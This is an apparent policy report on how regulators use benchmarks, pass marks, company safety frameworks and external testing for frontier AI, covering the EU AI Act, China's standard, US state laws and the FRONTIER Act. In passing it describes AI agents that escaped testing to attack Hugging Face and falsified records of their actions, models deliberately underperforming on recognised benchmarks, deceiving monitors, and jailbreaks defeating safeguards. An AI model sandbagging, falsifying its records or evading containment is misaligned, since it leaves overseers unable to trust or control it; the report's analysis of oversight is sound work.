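Two studies for the Commission's Joint Research Centre propose a larger role for benchmarks. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, would replace the guess from computing power with a measurement. They would run each model on a basket of benchmarks and add up its results *b*, using weights *w* from the same statistical method that Ren and colleagues used in their work on safetywashing. A model would have high-impact capabilities if

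*w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*b*ₙ ≥ the reference model's score

The basket could include six tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. A model that did poorly on individual tests would not have to take the rest. Hobbhahn and colleagues worked through an example with four of the tests, more than 30 models and OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference. They recommend updating the tests and the threshold every six months, possibly with private questions that developers can't train on.

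The choice of reference model would probably matter more than the weights. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, and many ordinary models would now match it, so a regulator who kept it as the reference would soon have a very long list. However, the act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. If the regulator raised the reference every six months to keep up with those models, a model could drop off the list because its rivals had improved, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker as before. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave this choice to the enforcement authority, and they leave open whether their method is suitable for legal classification.

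Vanschoren would add safety benchmarks as a second trigger, because a model with unexceptional general scores may still readily help with a cyberattack. The study proposes classifying models by combining the two results, but doesn't make clear whether one trigger is enough. The classification would depend on this for models with high general scores and good safety results, and for models with unexceptional general scores and poor safety results.

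| Model | If either trigger is enough | If the law requires both |
|---|---|---|
| Very capable, poor safety score | Covered | Covered |
| Very capable, good safety score | Covered | Not covered |
| Less capable, poor safety score | Covered | Not covered |
| Less capable, good safety score | Not covered | Not covered |

If the strict rules applied only to models with both a high capability score and a poor safety score, a developer could exempt a very capable model by adding a good filter. The developer would then have no special duties when the filter weakened or somebody stole the weights. Applying the rules to models with either score avoids this problem, but it would cover more models, including some weak ones that qualify only because a safety test was badly made.

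Vanschoren's plan for saving money partly conflicts with the second trigger. Every model would first undergo cheap tests of general capability, manipulation and loss of control. Models below the capability threshold would mostly be exempt from the expensive safety tests, unless the first round raised concerns or the developer intended them for sensitive work such as medical diagnosis. A small model with unusual skill in biology might therefore never undergo the test that would reveal that skill. Such models are probably rare, since Ren and colleagues found that hazardous knowledge tends to rise with general capability, but a developer could build one on purpose by training on specialist data.

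Vanschoren acknowledges that the tests aren't ready. The study describes cybersecurity benchmarks as quite mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control as at an early stage. Both studies carry a notice that they give their authors' opinions, not the Commission's position.

The Commission has moved slowly since then. Article 51 still had the 10^25 threshold in late July 2026. The members of the scientific panel, whose alerts can lead to a designation, started only in June. They discussed the scope of their first work on evaluations at a meeting on November 23, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

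Any threshold also depends on honest reporting. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, who warn that the act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify both computing use and evaluation results. Evaluation results should be easier to check, because a regulator with access to the model can rerun a benchmark but not the training.

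### China's pass marks

China sets numerical pass marks for AI services in its current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. It applies to generative AI services offered to the public, chiefly those that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The standard is recommended, but it is also meant to support the filing and registration of such services. The table gives the main figures from the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

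| What the test measures | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain any of 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for human checkers and 1,000 for software | At least 90% free of them |
| Whether the model refuses what it should | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers what it should | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

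Only the 90% mark is among the standard's main requirements. The question bank sizes, the sample sizes and the two refusal rates come from an appendix labelled "for reference". For refusals, the main text requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to draw out illegal content, and to answer all others.

Eight of the 31 risks concern what the standard calls socialist core values, such as inciting people to subvert the state, and nine concern discrimination. The others include copyright infringement, privacy violations and unreliable answers in sensitive services. Some entries, such as endangering national security or promoting terrorism, could cover a request for help with a weapon. But no entry deals specifically with biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so a pass provides little evidence about the catastrophic risks that European and American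 regulators worry about.

The questions that a model must answer have to cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, among other subjects. A company therefore can't pass by making its model refuse everything political, which would otherwise be the easiest way to reach the 90% mark. BioTIER's harmless biology questions address the same problem.

The 90% mark applies to what the model produces before any processing. A filter on the output therefore can't help a model reach the mark, and the results give the authorities some idea of how the model would behave if the filter failed. Other parts of the standard cover safeguards around the model, such as requirements that companies check what users type and suspend service to those who repeatedly enter illegal content.

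The service provider builds the question banks, runs the tests, and must carry out a new in-house assessment after an important update. Regulators and outside evaluators may use the standard as a reference. An earlier technical document, which AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* reproduces, also applied to service providers carrying out safety assessments. Some of the companies that take the test, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, helped draft the current standard.

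Writing the questions gives a company a lot of freedom. The appendix calls for at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14:

17 × 50 + 14 × 20 = 1,130

In a bank of 2,000, that leaves 870 questions that the company can devote to the categories where its model does best. The single percentage also doesn't show where the failures are. A model could fail all 50 questions on each of four kinds of discrimination, 200 in total, and still reach 90% if it answered everything else acceptably.

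### Do pass marks make a service safer?

A pass mark should help most with the worst products, because a company whose model fails has to improve it to comply, while one whose model already passes gains nothing from the rule by improving it further. It also gives developers a clear training target, which is useful if the test questions resemble what users ask.

The danger is that companies will train models to pass the test rather than to be safe. The Chinese standard suggests training a model with a bank of risky questions and then retesting it as one way to make it safer. The standard doesn't say that this is the same bank used for the official assessment, but the same company may write both. A model could learn to handle its developers' usual phrasing and still respond unsafely to questions written by other people. The appendix has companies update the assessment bank at least once a month,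 which should help if the new questions differ substantially from the old ones. GPT-4's results on old and new programming problems show how much scores on familiar and unfamiliar questions can differ.

The limit on particulates in the Gujarat trial worked as a pass mark. The limit stayed the same throughout, so emissions fell because of better measurement, backed by a regulator with real penalties. Companies that run China's AI tests have even more control over the result than Gujarat's plants had, because they also write the questions.

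In the US government's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, a common jailbreak defeated nearly all of the model's refusals. This is a reason to pair any pass mark for plain questions with one for questions under attack. The evaluation didn't test China's pass marks, since it measured resistance to an attack and took place before the standard came into force. A regulator could test those marks directly by putting secret questions to services that had already passed. If their scores dropped from 95% to 70%, the companies had mostly prepared for the questions they expected.

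### Screening models before outsiders test them

Benchmarks can also save outside testers' time, by picking out the models that need their attention. The following example is invented. A regulator is responsible for 100 models, of which five are dangerous, though nobody knows which. A benchmark flags four of the five dangerous models and ten of the 95 safe ones, so outsiders test 14. They detect 90% of the dangerous models they test. On average, the regulator catches

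4 × 0.9 = 3.6 dangerous models

If the external testers had tested all 100 models equally well, they would have caught an average of 5 × 0.9, or 4.5, dangerous models. The screen saves 86 tests but lets through an average of 0.9 more dangerous models.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends partly on what the audits cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their lowest level of audit costs very roughly $300,000 to $600,000. At those prices, 86 audits would cost about $26 million to $52 million, or about $29 million to $57 million for each additional dangerous model caught. That is very little compared with the cost of a pandemic, though it is a lot to spend on finding a chatbot that gives bad legal advice.

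When skilled testers are scarce, a screen can improve safety as well as save money. A few hundred specialists can't examine 100 models as carefully as 14. With the same total hours, each of the 100 would get about a seventh of the attention. If that lowered the detection rate from 90% to 72%, the outside testers would catch 3.6 of the 5 dangerous models (5 × 0.72), as many as with the screen. Below 72%, testing all 100 would catch fewer.

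A regulator can also loosen the criteria for flagging a model. In the table, the looser screen flags all five dangerous models along with 30 safe ones.

| Policy (invented figures) | Models tested | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screen | 14 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Looser screen | 35 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Test every model equally well | 100 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

A real regulator doesn't know how many dangerous models a screen has missed, whereas the example gives that information, which is why the looser screen looks like the obvious choice. The regulator can estimate the number by sending a few randomly chosen unflagged models to the testers. In the original example, ten random tests would have only about a one in ten chance of catching the missed model, but repeated over several years, they would show whether the screen missed one dangerous model in five or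 one in two. Random tests would also give developers less reason to aim for a low score, since a low score would no longer guarantee an exemption.

The averages are calculated as if the screen's misses were accidents. But a model might score low because it recognised the benchmark and underperformed, or because its developer wanted it to avoid the closer test. The screen would then let through one of the models the regulator most needed to examine. Outside testers might have trouble with that model too, so testing every model could recover less than calculated.

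Benchmark screening is most useful for the large number of small or slightly modified models, where one more missed danger is unlikely to be catastrophic. Leading models are few enough for outsiders to test them all, and they are also the most likely to recognise a test. A missed danger is harder to accept in models with public weights, because the developer can't recall them if the danger is discovered later. A company that keeps its weights private can still add a filter or withdraw the product.

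### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Regulators also rely on thresholds that developers write. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in which the research organisation SaferAI assesses 12 companies' published frameworks, explains how these thresholds should work. A company first decides how much risk it will accept, then picks a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard for its safeguards. The sign and the standard form an if-then rule. For example, if beginners complete a laboratory task twice as often with the model's help, the safeguards must withstand 100 hours of expert attack. If they can't, the company should pause.

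Most of the published frameworks are much vaguer than that. SaferAI's researchers scored the frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from established risk management methods, such as those used in aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Most companies also used phrases like "may consider" for serious steps, including pausing development. The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company may be more careful in practice than its framework suggests, but a regulator can't hold it to commitments that aren't in the framework.

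Laws now refer to the frameworks. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although the researchers note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Vague thresholds make it harder to prove that a company ignored them.

The same model could score above the pass mark at one company and below it at another, even if both used the same benchmark and the same mark. On OpenAI's test of laboratory knowledge, the way refusals were scored was enough to determine whether GPT-6 Astra crossed the warning level. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied even more, depending on how METR treated cheating. Two companies could also give the model different tools or amounts of computing time. They might sensibly choose different thresholds if one had much stronger safeguards.

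Several companies measure the risk of their models relative to competitors' models, so the order of release matters. If two companies build identical models, the first one released adds a new danger to the world and may cross the threshold. A month later, the second company can argue that its model adds almost nothing, because attackers could already use the first. Each judgment may be reasonable alone, but the researchers warn that the practice could let companies weaken their standards together. If each new release could be 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous model on the market, the accepted danger would double after about eight releases (1.1^8 ≈ 2.1).

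A regulator could prevent much of this by prescribing the test, the computing budget, the treatment of refusals and a baseline that doesn't change when a competitor releases a worse model. The regulator would then have to keep the test up to date, which developers can usually do faster. A more modest rule would let companies keep their own thresholds but require each to run one common test and state beforehand what score would lead it to add safeguards. Outsiders could then see when two companies had treated the same result differently and ask them why.

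## Where do laws require external testing?

As of December 2026, no binding law in the European Union or any US state requires AI developers to have outsiders test every leading model. The EU comes closest, since companies that sign its code of practice agree to bring in outside evaluators, and the European Commission can test models itself. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but the auditors will check whether a company follows the rules, not how dangerous its models are. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a provision that would have outsiders examine the models too. Under a bill in Congress, licensed organisations would judge whether the largest developers control their risks well enough.

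### The EU's binding act and voluntary code

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate models that pose systemic risk, including by attacking them as an adversary would, but it doesn't require outsiders to do this work. That requirement comes from the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a code for general-purpose AI that companies can choose to sign. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can also show that they comply with the act in other ways. A company that rejects the code could therefore rely on its own staff's tests if it persuaded the European Commission that they were good enough. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

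Appendix 3.5 of the code requires a signatory to have qualified independent evaluators, in addition to its own staff, test a model for each systemic risk before releasing it. The code names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Evaluators are independent if they don't depend on the company financially or operationally and the company can't control their conclusions.

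Signatories must give these evaluators the resources that the code requires for in-house testing teams, including enough computing power, relevant information such as earlier test results and, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the code, 20 business days counts as enough testing time for most risks and methods. By comparison, Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. Signatories also may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' permission, which makes it harder to learn the test questions and train a model to answer them.

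Other parts of the duty are vague. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. An evaluator might think that a test for deception requires access to the model's written reasoning, and the company might disagree.

### When a signatory can skip the outside test

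The code has two exceptions, and the first depends partly on benchmarks. A company doesn't need outside evaluators for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risk the company has reason to consider acceptable. The new model must meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, apart from a negligible margin or a small gain that doesn't materially increase the risk.
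- The company knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

Suppose a reference model scores 60% on a biology benchmark and 45% on a hacking benchmark. A new model that scores 58% on biology and 55% on hacking could skip the external test for biological weapons, but not the one for cyberattacks.

This exception saves testers' scarce time, as screening does. A company's new flagship will usually score higher than its predecessors, so the exception should mainly apply to smaller models and minor updates. But the code calls for "light-weight" benchmarks, which can miss a large difference between models. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same on Irregular's short evasion tasks, but only Astra could solve AISI's hardest network. A company that knew about AISI's result couldn't use the exception for cyber risk, but a company that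 ran only light-weight benchmarks might not know about the difference.

The reference model also does not need to have had an external test. It can be any model released before the code's publication in July 2025, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

Under the second exception, a company can go ahead without external testers if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search. A company that uses this exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risk is acceptable, but the code doesn't specify by how much. There are only a few hundred full-time testers, so some searches may fail even if the company makes a real effort. A company could also make failure more likely by offering testers poor terms.

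### Duties after release

Signatories must keep monitoring their models once the models are on the market. Under Measure 3.5 of the code, they must also give independent evaluators free access to the released model and to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith. This promise gives outside researchers some of the protection that Brundage and colleagues want from "safe harbors", but only against companies that sign the code.

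The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

These reporting periods start when the company learns that its model was involved, so they speed up reporting but not detection. OpenAI took at least a week to discover that its own agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face, and a five-day limit would have started only then.

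### The Commission's own power to test

The Commission has been able to enforce the act since August 2, 2026, including against companies that haven't signed the code. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model when a company's documents don't show whether the company complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing, and it can demand access to the model through an interface or access to its source code.

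A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have the company recall it. But the Commission doesn't have to test any particular model, and developers don't need its approval before releasing one.

The Commission may soon open the first formal investigations. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open them against Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had hacked outside systems during tests. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026), the Commission had reportedly already asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such tests.

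Article 2(8) of the act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased prototype, so OpenAI could argue that the act didn't apply to those agents.

The Commission could answer that the exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", and that the agents attacked a real company. However, the act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which doesn't describe an accidental escape very well. The stronger answer may be that the rest of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the exemption wouldn't cover because OpenAI had already put it on the market.

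If the companies are right, the EU's rules don't apply at the stage of development where the attack on Hugging Face began. A developer could test a very capable model carelessly for months, and the Commission would have no power under the act until the developer was close to selling the model.

### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws avoid this dispute by expressly covering models that a company uses only internally. But they apply to fewer developers. They define a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The hypothetical model discussed earlier, trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, would be subject to the EU's strictest rules but not to the state laws.

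California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but neither law requires it to use outside evaluators. Advocates had pushed for mandatory audits in both states, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that neither final law included them.

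Illinois's SB 315 adds independent verification to laws that had relied on developers' own documents, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Another firm, DLA Piper (2026), calls Illinois the first state to require "third-party audits of artificial intelligence (AI) models", which could be misleading. The enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly requires the audit firm to have model safety experts available, but only to check compliance, not to test a model.

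Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, though the company may make them read it on its premises and forbid notes or copies. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It must also describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows.

The Illinois act forbids the company and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, as polluting plants did under Gujarat's old system. Illinois also has no equivalent of the unannounced rechecks that exposed false readings in Gujarat.

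Only the state attorney general can enforce the Illinois act. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A million dollars is less than 0.2% of the revenue of any company required to have an audit, while the EU can fine companies 3% of their revenue. A bad audit may therefore harm a company more by damaging its reputation than by leading to fines.

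Every three months, large developers must normally also send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The agency could learn from these summaries about a problem that customers couldn't notice because the model is unreleased. But the summaries come from the developers, and the yearly audit is the only outside check on the process behind them.

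### The Massachusetts provision

The Massachusetts Senate wants outsiders to assess the models as well. On July 24, 2026, it approved an economic development bill with AI rules attached, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment dated the day before, sets out a cycle of reports and evaluations.

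A large developer would publish a report every 180 days on the catastrophic risks its models pose, including the risk that remains once its safeguards are in place. The report would also cover any internal model materially more capable than those the company has released. At least every 120 days, outside evaluators would make their own assessment of each kind of catastrophic risk and of how far the models could automate AI research, and would state whether they disagree with the company's report.

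The company would give the evaluators access to its most capable models and unredacted documents, and reasonable answers to their questions. The evaluators would publish their own report, with only the redactions the law allows. A separate yearly audit, much like the one in Illinois, would check compliance.

The amendment doesn't prescribe any particular test, so a weak evaluator could rely heavily on the company's own results. But evaluators would have to disclose their methods, and the attorney general could publish ratings of how thorough they are.

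The companies that would have to comply with the Massachusetts proposal are divided. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Anthropic called it the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country. OpenAI prefers a uniform standard in line with the Illinois law. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

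OpenAI also warns that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks that worry lawmakers. This objection has only limited force under the July 23 amendment, which ties evaluations to the calendar and to the company's risk reports rather than to releases. A company could therefore launch a model without waiting for an evaluation, and the state couldn't use the findings to halt development. The evaluations would still take up engineers' time, and a company might delay a launch that it expected evaluators to criticise.

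The same schedule makes the provision a weaker safeguard, because a new model could be on sale for almost four months before an outsider examined it. Under the EU code, the outside test comes before the release.

The evaluations would also need a lot of testers. One every 120 days means at least three a year for each company. If each took the 20 business days that the EU code suggests, or about 28 calendar days, a team would spend nearly a quarter of its time on one company:

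28 ÷ 120 ≈ 23%

The amendment tries to increase the supply of testers. The attorney general would set standards for evaluators, explore licensing them and, if lawmakers provide the money, arrange public or pooled funding. Until that funding exists, developers could pay evaluators at market rates. The attorney general would have a year to produce the plan, while the evaluation requirement would begin on January 1, 2027, or 180 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The first evaluations could therefore happen before anyone has defined what makes an evaluator qualified.

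The provision must first survive negotiations between the two chambers. Mendelsohn reports that the House passed its version of the bill 148 to 2, without the AI rules, and that both chambers appointed negotiators on July 30. Governor Maura Healey didn't include the rules in her original proposal. Any bill that doesn't reach her by January 5, 2027 will expire, and the House majority leader doubted that all 13 outstanding bills would make it (Lisinski, 2026, *Lower your expectations*). Lawmakers were still unsure on December 3 (Lisinski, 2026, *Amid legislative freeze, annual spending bill is already one of the latest*). Negotiators could also drop the AI rules and keep the rest of the bill.

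### The FRONTIER Act in Congress

A federal law could replace all of these state rules. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer, each with all the duties of the tiers below it.

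| Tier | Who belongs to it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | None, but the developer reports on each new model |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Ongoing assessment by a licensed organisation |

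The "large" tier would include some companies that the Illinois audit does not cover, such as a start-up that has spent $2 billion on AI but earned $100 million.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether a very large developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards control catastrophic risk well enough. A developer that followed its framework perfectly could still get a bad report if the framework was weak. The bill doesn't explicitly require the verifier to test a model. But a verifier would have to tell the government which benchmarks and methods it planned to use before it could get a licence, and the developer would have to give it access to records, staff and systems.

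The bill's standard may be harder to apply than a benchmark or a red-team test, because under it safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two verifiers could agree on how much a model would help somebody make a weapon but disagree about the value of the medicines it might help discover.

Verifiers would report at least every six months, and more often if they thought the risk required it. They would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't get the conclusions softened before the government read them. The company would publish a redacted version within 30 days, and federal officials could review redactions that seemed too broad. The government would get more information than it does under the voluntary arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI, where the companies can redact confidential material.

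The government could fine a developer up to $1 million a day for each violation, so refusing access for a month could cost $30 million. A verifier could lose its licence if the models it approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. But people harmed in a catastrophe couldn't sue a licensed verifier unless it committed wilful misconduct. This protection should encourage small testers to take on risky models, though it comes close to the blanket immunity that Brundage and colleagues oppose.

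The bill would also give developers 72 hours to report any loss of control of a frontier model. The Illinois law sets the same time limit but counts a loss of control only if somebody is killed or injured. Illinois separately requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get round their monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, with no known injuries, might still be reportable there because some agents falsified records of their actions.

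In return for these federal duties, states could no longer impose their own rules on auditing, verification or incident reporting for catastrophic AI risk. That would probably rule out the Massachusetts evaluations, so developers in the middle tier would need only a compliance audit instead of having outsiders assess their models.

Other members of Congress have tried to require government testing before release. In September 2026, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have given the government 45 days of access to a model before its release. If the bill meant calendar days, that is about 32 working days, compared with 20 in the EU code. Under a voluntary accord signed at the same time, testing still requires companies' consent. An earlier bill from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have had the Department of Energy test the most powerful models before they went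 on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

### Britain and the Paris Call

Britain has no law requiring developers to submit models for testing. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). On November 9, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed one set of principles, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (November 2026) notes that the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

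### The rules compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026. "Large developers" are those above the revenue or spending threshold of the law in question.

| Rule | Who is covered | What outsiders do, and when | Their access | Maximum fine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, Appendix 3.5 | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Independent evaluators test the model before release, with two exceptions | The model, a version with few safeguards where appropriate, and test information | None for breaking the code itself | In effect, but voluntary |
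| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Developers of general-purpose models | The Commission or its experts may test a model when they see a need | The model through an interface, or its source code | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Large developers | Nothing required, but developers disclose any outside evaluation | None required | $1 million per violation | In force |
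| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | Nothing required, but developers disclose any outside evaluation | None required | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | A private auditor checks compliance every year | Unredacted documents | $1 million, then $3 million | Signed, with audits from 2028 |
| Massachusetts Senate provision | Large developers | Independent evaluators assess models at least every 120 days, and an auditor checks compliance every year | The most capable models, unredacted documents and answers from the company | Depends on the final text | In negotiation, expires January 5, 2027 |
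| FRONTIER Act | Large and very large developers | An auditor checks compliance every year, and a licensed verifier assesses very large developers at least every six months | Records, staff and systems | $1 million per violation per day | Bill in the House |

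## Should a failed test be able to stop a release?

A failed test should probably be able to stop a release when the danger is grave and the company couldn't undo the release later. Requiring every new model to pass a test first is harder to justify, because today's tests are much better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. People use "release gate" to mean either a veto, which lets a regulator block a model only after a bad result, or an approval rule, which holds back every model until the regulator accepts its results. Neither the EU nor any US state requires such approval, though the European Commission can restrict a model's sale.

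### Why some people want a gate

A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so a regulator who wants to prevent their misuse has to act before publication.

Competition also rewards companies for releasing early. Suppose another month of testing would cost a company $100 million in sales and have a one in 1,000 chance of preventing a disaster that would do $500 billion of damage. On average, the extra testing would save society $500 million, far more than it costs. But a company worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, however large the disaster, so the testing would save the company at most $50 million on average. The company would make more money by releasing the model immediately, even if its managers had estimated the risk correctly.

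Many advocates add that companies shouldn't set their own safety rules. On September 16, 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals made this case in a letter to the Senate, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies. They pointed to that summer's incidents with AI agents and to whistleblowers' accounts, and argued that when openness is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose. They asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits of models before companies deploy them internally or publicly. The letter doesn't ask for a power to block releases, and a government could enforce its standards with fines instead, though a fine can't retrieve a model's weights once they have been published.

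The power to block releases can also improve the tests. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a good model for AI regulation. It explains that companies test more, and follow the regulator's methods more closely, when they need its consent to sell. A company with other products in development also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust, since it will soon need consent again. An AI developer that releases several models a year would be in the same position.

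### Why others oppose one

Opponents reply that the tests are too immature to decide whether a model can be released. A company could lose months of sales over a result that another competent team might not reproduce.

A government review lasting a few weeks also can't cover everything a general-purpose model might do. Drug reviewers usually ask whether a product treats a particular disease safely. A single AI model may write software, advise patients and plan experiments, and customers will connect it to tools the reviewers have never seen. This is a good reason not to treat a pass as proof that a model is safe, but it is a weaker objection to blocking releases only over a few grave dangers, such as help with biological weapons, that reviewers can test for specifically.

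Holding back a safe model until it is approved also deprives researchers, businesses and security teams of its use, and foreign competitors may not wait. Carpenter and Ezell warn that looser rules abroad could attract laboratories and computing centres. But in drug regulation, European countries that once demanded less evidence than the United States moved towards the stricter American rules.

Whether a test that can block releases protects large companies from competition depends partly on which developers have to pass it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest, as an illustration, rules that cover only developers spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of their lowest level of audit at $600,000 or less, which is at most 0.06% of such a budget. For a newcomer, the wait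 could matter more than the fee, because a company whose only product is under review has nothing to sell, while an established company can keep selling its old model.

A government might also use the power to block releases against a company it dislikes. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, so Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter didn't give details of its security concern. The company understood that somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen the method used to find a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. Before the launch,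 testers from the US and British governments, private organisations and Anthropic had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a general bypass.

Anthropic argued that applying this standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. The company had an interest in playing down the danger. Outsiders can't check its account against the order, which the government hasn't made public, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

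The case supports both sides. It shows how a government could stop a model for poor or political reasons, but also that a government can do so without a formal gate and without publishing a test result, a standard or an explanation. A gate that required written reasons and allowed appeals might therefore restrain political misuse. The case also shows how quickly a company that keeps its weights private can withdraw a model. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by the time ABC News published *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline to comply* (2026) shortly after midnight.

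### How far drug approval is a guide

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which companies must test a product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether they may proceed. They describe the assumptions behind such a system.

| What drug approval assumes | Why this mostly holds for drugs | Where frontier AI doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can identify the product | A drug is a particular molecule | Developers and customers keep modifying models and the software around them |
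| The regulator knows who develops products | Development is expensive, and companies identify themselves to get patents | The leading developers are well known, but cheaper methods could bring in many small ones |
| Tests can put a probability on harm | Doctors know which harms to look for, and trials include many patients | Some of the harms have never happened, and nobody may be able to assign them a probability |
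| The regulator can observe the tests | Companies register drugs before testing them on people, and hospitals take part | Developers may not share or even document their internal tests |
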